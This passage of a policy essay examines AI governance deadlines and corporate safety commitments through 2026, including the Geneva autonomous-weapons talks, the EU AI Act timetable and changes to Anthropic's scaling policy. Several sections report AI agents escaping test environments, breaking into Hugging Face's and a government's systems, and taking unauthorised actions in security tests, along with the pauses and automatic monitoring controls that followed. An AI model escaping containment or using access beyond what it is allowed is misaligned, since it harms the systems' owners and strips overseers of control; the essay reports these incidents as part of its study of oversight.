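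Russia and the United States opposed a new treaty. Both had argued that existing law was sufficient, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August. On the first day in Geneva, Russia blocked the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations had to continue in informal sessions to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

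Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

Magnus Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, followed the text through the final night. The table is based on his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

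| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly spells out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to become a protocol |
| Later that night | The same, without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
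| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" even after the others had stopped insisting on a treaty. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it is binding.

A settlement in the last hours fits the results of laboratory experiments on bargaining. But in those experiments both players lost the money if time ran out. In Geneva, failure would have left the law as it was, which suited Russia and the United States well enough. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted rules softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. The deadline therefore put pressure mainly on those countries, which had asked for it.

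Russia did accept something, though, when it could have vetoed everything. One plausible reason is that if the talks had collapsed completely, the other countries would have moved to a forum where Russia has no veto. Belgium had warned in October that failing to agree on a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the CCW.

### A missed deadline or a first mandate to draft

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). According to Jurist, the Swiss pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view the outcome negatively.

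Campaigners saw the outcome as another delay. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments had put the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Both readings are accurate. The 2026 deadline for agreement failed completely, since there is no treaty and no agreement to negotiate one. But the new mandate is a small advance within the CCW's own process, because the expert group had been working on elements of an instrument and now has to draft the instrument itself. A finished draft would also be useful to governments that later decided to adopt it outside the CCW. However, any party can still block the draft in 2028, or agree to it only as voluntary guidelines.

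It is hard to tell whether the Secretary-General's date had any effect. The review conference would have taken place in 2026 anyway, and the parties would have had to decide then what the expert group would do next. The date may have helped campaigners argue for two years instead of the five the United States wanted, but the war in Ukraine may also have helped them.

Meanwhile, armies have kept developing the weapons. In their 2023 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric mentioned increasing reports of testing and use. Activists now say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in conflict zones, though not widely. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. If more armies rely on such weapons by 2028, giving them up may be harder than it would have been in 2023.

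### Leaving the consensus rule behind

Governments have twice responded to deadlock in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) by negotiating elsewhere to a deadline of their own. In 1996, the CCW's parties restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited other governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. They had fourteen months to negotiate, and no draft treaty had the support of all the major powers. That December, 122 governments signed the ban.

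Norway did the same with cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The CCW's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty in November 2006. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted one in May 2008 and opened it for signature that December.

These are the best examples of agreement deadlines that worked on weapons. The governments that set the dates also had to meet them, and they had decided in advance to go ahead without any that refused. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Several European countries close to Russia have since withdrawn from the mine ban because Russia isn't bound by it.

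The same route is open for autonomous weapons, and Løvold argues that governments serious about rules now have to take it. It would probably produce a stronger text than the CCW can, but it is much less certain to change what the leading military powers build. A ban can stigmatise a weapon and so discourage countries outside the treaty, as many people believe the mine ban did, but mines were old technology that most rich armies could do without.

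### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people asked governments for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reported that they included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By mid-2026 the campaign listed more than 300 individuals and over 90 organisations as supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

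Governments were asked to do a lot in fifteen months. They were to agree on red lines and ensure that these were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers didn't endorse a particular set of lines, because they wanted scientists and diplomats to define them. Governments would therefore have had to choose, word and negotiate the prohibitions, and build a way to enforce them, before 2027.

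The organisers chose 2026 because they expected the danger to grow quickly. They cited forecasts that AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet without help as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. That is a better reason for choosing a date than that it is a round number, though such forecasts are very uncertain.

But the plan set out by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for much less than its headline did:

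- In February 2026, governments at the AI summit in India could endorse a first set of red lines.
- In July, the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance could define clear and verifiable ones in an outcome document.
- By the end of the year, either the General Assembly could begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments could launch negotiations on a treaty.

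Under this plan, treaty talks would only begin at the end of 2026, with no enforced agreement by then. As with autonomous weapons, the deadline had a demanding version and an easier one, and supporters could have claimed success if only the easier one was met.

Governments didn't follow the plan. The Indian summit ended with a general, voluntary declaration that set no red lines. The UN held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that Guterres called there for worldwide controls on AI, proposed a pledge on children's safety and announced that more than 20 countries supported a network to help other countries build AI expertise. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline.

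The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and workshops at which participants repeatedly named the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This suggests that governments would have little trouble choosing topics, but agreeing on what to do about them is harder. Almost every government opposes AI-assisted bioweapons, but the Geneva talks stalled over a topic that had been on the agenda for more than a decade.

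In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments had not agreed on international red lines for AI. AI companies reached an accord in September, but it is not an agreement between governments.

The clearest red line that the United States and China have both accepted had no deadline. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had a reason to want AI to control that decision, and the statement does not provide for inspections. It does show that two rivals can agree quickly, even without a deadline, on a prohibition that requires neither to give up anything it wants.

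### Twenty-one countries and a new one-year deadline

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports, they made three requests:

- AI companies should test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
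- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

This is the most that a group of national leaders had jointly asked for on frontier AI, but it is not the agreement the red-lines campaign wanted. The requests concern testing and oversight, and the leaders promised only to "consider" the new body. Its emergency meetings would depend on capability thresholds instead of dates. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India.

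The campaign may have contributed to this statement, but the more immediate reason the leaders gave was that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Events like these might have produced a similar statement even if nobody had proposed a deadline.

Soon afterwards, Guterres made his call for a global framework within a year. Euronews reported it on 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference ended. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to press for the framework.

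"Framework" is a looser term than "legally binding instrument". A short list of principles or a plan for further meetings could qualify. This makes the deadline easier to meet, but leaves it unclear what governments would have to do differently afterwards. Britain's coming G20 presidency could provide one opportunity, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during it.

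### The European Union's staged AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages so that companies and regulators had time to prepare.

| Original date | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Applied on time |
| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice for developers of general-purpose models | Published on 10 July 2025 |
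| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Applied on time |
| 2 August 2025 | National authorities named by each member state | Many states were late |
| 2 February 2026 | Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk | Late |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

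Most of the deadlines that were met were dates when a legal duty began automatically. When an official body had to produce something first, it was usually late. Nothing happened to the Commission when it missed the date for its guidelines, or to most governments when they failed to name an authority.

These delays undermined the later dates. A company building a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, was supposed to rely on technical standards that explained how to meet the law's general requirements. The European standards organisations missed their original deadline of April 2025 for finishing these standards. The Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply without standards, guidance or, in some countries, a regulator. It also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation for European business.

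In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The latest possible start would be December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Lawmakers preferred certainty and made these the fixed start dates. If the standards are late again, the EU will again have to choose between postponing the duties and applying them without the standards.

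Critics of the delay can argue that it rewarded the people who caused it. Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards, and a company that dislikes the new duties gains when the standards are late. This argument holds even if nobody stalled on purpose, because nobody involved lost anything by being slow. By contrast, chemical and waste companies facing America's 1984 land-disposal bans needed the regulator's standards to stay in business.

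The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, but a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. The code of practice was more than two months late but came out three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. A few large developers had to act, and they had a usable text to follow. The high-risk rules are much harder to prepare for because they cover thousands of firms in very different industries.

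The AI Act therefore offers some evidence that legally binding dates affect behaviour. Many companies signed the code in the weeks around the deadline, probably because the duties were about to start. But the Commission, which had refused a pause in July, proposed one in November, so a company that had spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 learned that it could have waited. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts that such companies will take the next date less seriously.

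### A deadline the United States met

Executive Order 14409 set an August 2026 deadline for a voluntary framework for testing AI models, and officials reportedly finished it on time. By that simple measure, it is the most successful deadline of the year.

This deadline was also the easiest to meet, because an American president can instruct federal agencies without asking Congress or another government, and the agencies had to produce a procedure, which is mostly writing. The deadline covered only the framework, not the tests. The framework is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to submit a model without breaking any rule.

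By meeting the deadline, officials gave willing developers a way to have their models tested. That may be valuable, since officials and companies that have agreed on a procedure can start testing quickly when a worrying model appears. But meeting the deadline does not show that the procedure has made AI safer. To judge that, one would need to know how many developers take part, how long before release testers get access, and whether a bad result has ever delayed or changed a model.

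An earlier order shows that meeting early deadlines does not guarantee that the remaining work will be finished. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave agencies dozens of AI tasks with deadlines, many of them within a year. The White House repeatedly announced that agencies had completed every task due so far. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A proposed rule requiring developers to report regularly on their most powerful models was still unfinished, and the government never adopted it.

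Some of the work survived. The government's AI Safety Institute, to which companies had already submitted models, continued under a new name with a narrower mission. But the order's duties lasted less than fifteen months, even though the agencies had apparently met nearly every deadline. The White House was reporting on its own performance, and a document finished by the deadline counts as a success even if it is not useful.

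### Authority, votes and defaults

| Deadline | Who set it | Whose agreement it needed | If nobody acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons treaty, 2026 | UN Secretary-General | All 128 CCW parties, unless states went elsewhere | No new rules | Missed |
| AI red lines, end of 2026 | Campaigners | Any governments willing to sign | No new rules | No agreement by early December |
| Global AI framework, late 2027 | UN Secretary-General | As many governments as possible | No new rules | Not yet due |
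| EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | EU lawmakers | Nobody's, because it was already law | Duties began | Applied on time |
| EU high-risk duties, August 2026 | EU lawmakers | Nobody's, because it was already law | Duties began | Postponed by 16 months |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | US president | Agencies under the president | No framework | Reportedly met |

Authority over the outcome explains much of this pattern. The president could order the work and EU lawmakers could set the day duties began, while Guterres and the campaigners could only ask. Even EU lawmakers, however, couldn't ensure by law that standards would be ready. The difficulty of the tasks also matters, but we can't separate its effect from that of authority in these cases, because the people with the most authority also set some of the easiest tasks.

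Together, the voting rule and the default determine who has to build a coalition. In Geneva, supporters of new rules needed every party to agree, so a single objection could block them. In the EU, the duties would have started by default, so those who wanted a delay had to win a majority in the European Parliament and the support of enough member governments.

A protective default still holds only as long as a majority supports it. European lawmakers agreed on the delay within seven months of the Commission's proposal because unready companies and regulators both wanted it. The same default might hold better where fewer of the people responsible for preparing would benefit from delay.

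The Secretary-General set the 2026 date for autonomous weapons, but the parties set the 2028 date themselves. If the expert group has no draft by then, they will have failed at their own task. But every party still has a veto, and a failure would again leave the law unchanged. Unless the governments that want a treaty are visibly ready to negotiate somewhere else, Russia and the United States will have little more reason to accept binding rules in 2028 than they had in 2026.

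## Commitments made by AI companies

An AI company can keep most of its promises without anyone else's agreement, so deadlines should be easier for it to meet than they were for the diplomats in Geneva. Since 2023, developers have made promises with deadlines, promises without deadlines, and if-then commitments, sometimes in the same document.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, required each framework to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to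 develop or deploy the model at all.

Four more companies joined later. The table combines a March 2025 survey by METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Outcome | Original sixteen | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
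| Only a draft by March 2025 | xAI | |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

xAI's draft promised a final version within three months. The company took six, finishing on 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). There is some disagreement about Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credits it with a framework, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) agrees with METR that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

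The deadline probably prompted some companies to write frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed, so the deadline can't have prompted those. But more than half of the twelve frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR's survey listed all twelve by March, so most of them appeared within weeks of the Paris summit.

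The companies' written responses often lacked substance. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies. It found that ten had missed at least one part of the promise, and gave six of them an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

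Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossibly high standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. However, the criteria came from an earlier paper led by one of the same researchers, and a young industry was bound to do badly on them. The team graded only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would have scored poorly.

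Vagueness is still a serious problem. Many frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to big decisions such as pausing development, and it is very hard for a company to break a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, even though the companies had promised in Seoul to explain such changes publicly.

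Halting development or deployment was the most demanding part of the Seoul promise and the part companies most often left out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Cohere's had neither. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a document that lacked some of the promised content.

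### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI gave a new "superalignment" team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that the team never received its 20 percent.

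The deadline would have been July 2027, so OpenAI never technically missed it. Whether the problem was "solved" would have been hard to judge, since OpenAI's test was whether it could convince other experts. The computing power should have been easier to check, but OpenAI could spread it over the four years and published no schedule, so outsiders had no date before 2027 on which they could say the company was behind. A yearly figure for computing power would have exposed a shortfall while the team still existed.

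### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the White House that had no deadlines. The promises were to take effect "immediately", according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test models before releasing them, invest in protecting model weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and report what their systems could and couldn't do.

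Compliance was uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study that found companies did best on marking AI content and worst on securing model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies that eventually signed. On average, the companies earned only about half of the available points overall and 17 percent for securing weights. Researchers could count only what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret, so actual practice may be better than the scores indicate.

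A commitment to test before release has a natural deadline because the release is public. A commitment to "investing in" security sets no date or amount, so a company that spends anything can claim to have met it. The Seoul promise was easier to judge because anyone could check on 10 February 2025 which companies had published a framework.

### If-then promises in practice

The frameworks are mostly if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky described, with tests during training and before release to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's two-level framework, a model at the "high" level needs safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and one at the "critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

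Anthropic provides the best example of such a promise being kept. In May 2025 it turned on its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are filters and security measures against the theft or misuse of models that might help make chemical or biological weapons. It did this as a precaution, without being sure that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed its staff to build better filters. That is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and Anthropic published the rule requiring them before it had a model that needed them.

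Eight days before activating the safeguards, Anthropic changed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It had also relaxed an earlier time limit. The first version of the policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

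### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten policy without that promise. Karnofsky, whose primer had made the case for if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

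Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for dropping the company's promise to pause dangerous AI development. According to the policy, if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

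Anthropic had other reasons as well: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and it expected to need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep or improve its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. The stronger measures it had promised are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will adopt only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

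In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause attracts attention, but publishing a report that admits high risk and then going ahead may not. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Still, they came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it, mainly because its public safety goals and regular risk reports make Anthropic more transparent. The loss of the promise troubled them less than it did others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

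Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This made the promise conditional on rivals' behavior long before Anthropic removed it, but the condition was in a footnote, and many people had read the promise as binding.

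The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but gives it credit for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking them later. That seems right, but the timing reflects less well on Anthropic. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Reaching that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. The new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

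Williams and Freund point to a related problem with the old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, which resembles the ratchet effect.

In July 2026, a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for strict AI regulation and chose reviewers who share many of its concerns, but Anthropic's own documents support the panel's finding about that company.

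### Dated goals in the new policy

Anthropic partly replaced its pause promise with a list of goals with target dates, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its new policy requires it to publish. Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments". The table is based on the current roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old versions.

| Goal | First target date | What happened |
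|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
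| Check systematically that models follow Anthropic's written principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Find flaws in safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |

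This is a decent record, though Anthropic assessed it itself. The goal it met early is the most impressive because the test for it was set in advance. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with bounty hunters trying to get past the company's biological-weapons filters. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet this goal, but was highly confident about the two goals due in April, which involved choosing projects and writing an internal report.

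The retired goal shows that a deadline can pass without a clear statement of whether the goal was met. Anthropic had promised, among other things, to check a sample of its training data against its written principles and to test its safety arguments thoroughly. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing its other reviews had missed, which may have been sensible. It also did less of the testing than it had intended. Most people would call that a partial miss, but the archive lists the goal as "retired". The original wording is still available for comparison, unlike the 2020 emissions targets that companies quietly stopped reporting on.

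Anthropic said it moved the May date so that the same staff could work on more urgent security improvements. Outsiders can't tell whether that was good judgement or an excuse for being late. Williams and Freund similarly criticize the overall arrangement, in which Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, which is different from checking whether a goal was worth setting.

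California's SB 53 adds some pressure by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The maximum fine is about a millionth of Anthropic's value, which investors put at $965 billion in May 2026. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a document separate from its roadmap, so missing a roadmap date presumably wouldn't lead to a fine.

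### Pauses in the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks. In August it also delayed work on a new model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

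OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development at that level, so an if-then commitment seems to have worked. But OpenAI alone decided when the commitment applied. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might already have crossed the "critical" threshold, which OpenAI would not confirm. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

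Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By early September it had disclosed a voluntary pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after Claude models took unauthorised actions in security tests. Six months earlier it had removed its promise to pause, and in April it had added a line to its policy saying that it remained free to do so.

Both companies brought in METR to review the incidents and also built automatic controls. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the model's work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. The system combines a condition, a short deadline and a default consequence, and nobody has to decide under pressure that a pause is justified.

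### Calls to slow down together

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

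Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in an essay called "We must pace the frontier". He wanted companies to slow down at once, and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

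The essay's most concrete promise was to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei's other proposals required government action. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes them as ranging from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, which he thought the most feasible, to a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

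| Action or promise | Date | Condition | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Two weeks for some training | A break-in, then a possible "critical" threshold | METR and others, after the break-in |
| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks | None set in advance | METR, after the incidents |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | If slowing down becomes necessary | None yet |
| Access for evaluators | Anthropic's commitment immediate, OpenAI's undated | None | The evaluators |

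Since then Anthropic has set itself the two policy goals due in December and January. The first covers how evaluators should be funded and kept independent, and the second covers the pace of development. Both deadlines are for publishing proposals, so Anthropic could meet them without slowing its AI development.

*Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (Euronews, 2026) reports that leading AI and technology companies signed the accord at the end of September, after a meeting at the White House. The report came a week after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website. A "morally binding" accord has no legal penalty, and self-policing leaves each company to judge its own conduct. Signing may make bad behavior more embarrassing. But Anthropic's old promise to pause was also public and self-policed, and Anthropic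 withdrew it when the disadvantages of keeping it looked too great.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that when pacing AI development, companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. This if-then approach makes sense when nobody knows how long a safeguard will take to build. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants slowdowns to be "predictable" and "verifiable" rather than ad hoc. Toner's approach needs checks like Adler's, because a company that sets its own standard can decide at any time that it has met it.

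### Have if-then promises held better than dated ones?

So far, whether companies kept a promise has depended more on how burdensome it was than on whether it set a deadline or an if-then condition. They mostly kept the less burdensome ones. Ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories published a framework or a draft around the deadline, and Anthropic met most of its roadmap dates. Anthropic also carried out its if-then promise on ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it could do without unreasonable burden. Companies did worse on more burdensome promises of both kinds. OpenAI abandoned its four-year plan, and Anthropic dropped its if-then promise to pause.

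OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the main exception, since delaying a flagship model is expensive. But the delay came right after a public and embarrassing security failure, and a company in that position might well have paused without any framework, as Anthropic did.

On the limited evidence so far, if-then commitments have produced more safeguards, but failures to meet dated commitments have been easier to see. METR could list the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, whereas critics had to argue about whether Anthropic had broken a commitment when it changed its thresholds shortly before they might have applied.

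Competition explains part of the retreat. Anthropic's argument describes a version of the free-rider problem that weakens treaties. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also cited "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Under some frameworks, companies now measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so one careless company can lower the standard for the rest.

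But competition doesn't explain everything. Writing a framework costs a large company very little, so Mistral and the others that published none can't easily blame their rivals. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen" when it removed the promise. Both leading companies then paused some training for weeks in 2026 and remained at the front of the field. Companies can evidently pause briefly without falling behind, although they might not be able to pause for a year.

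Competition is also a convenient excuse, because a company that wanted to release its models sooner would give the same reason as one that was sincerely worried about less careful rivals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of using safety to concentrate power in Anthropic. A better test of sincerity would be whether these companies accept a slowdown that also binds their competitors and that outsiders can verify. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to address safety, so at least some of the measures he endorsed could begin without either.

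## How much AI capability changes before a deadline arrives

Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave their experts about two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons. How much AI will improve in that time depends heavily on which ability one measures.

### Two measures of the pace

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI ability by how long a task takes a person. METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though it usually works several times faster than the person.

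*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 gave a shorter doubling time of about 129 days for models released since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones, and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

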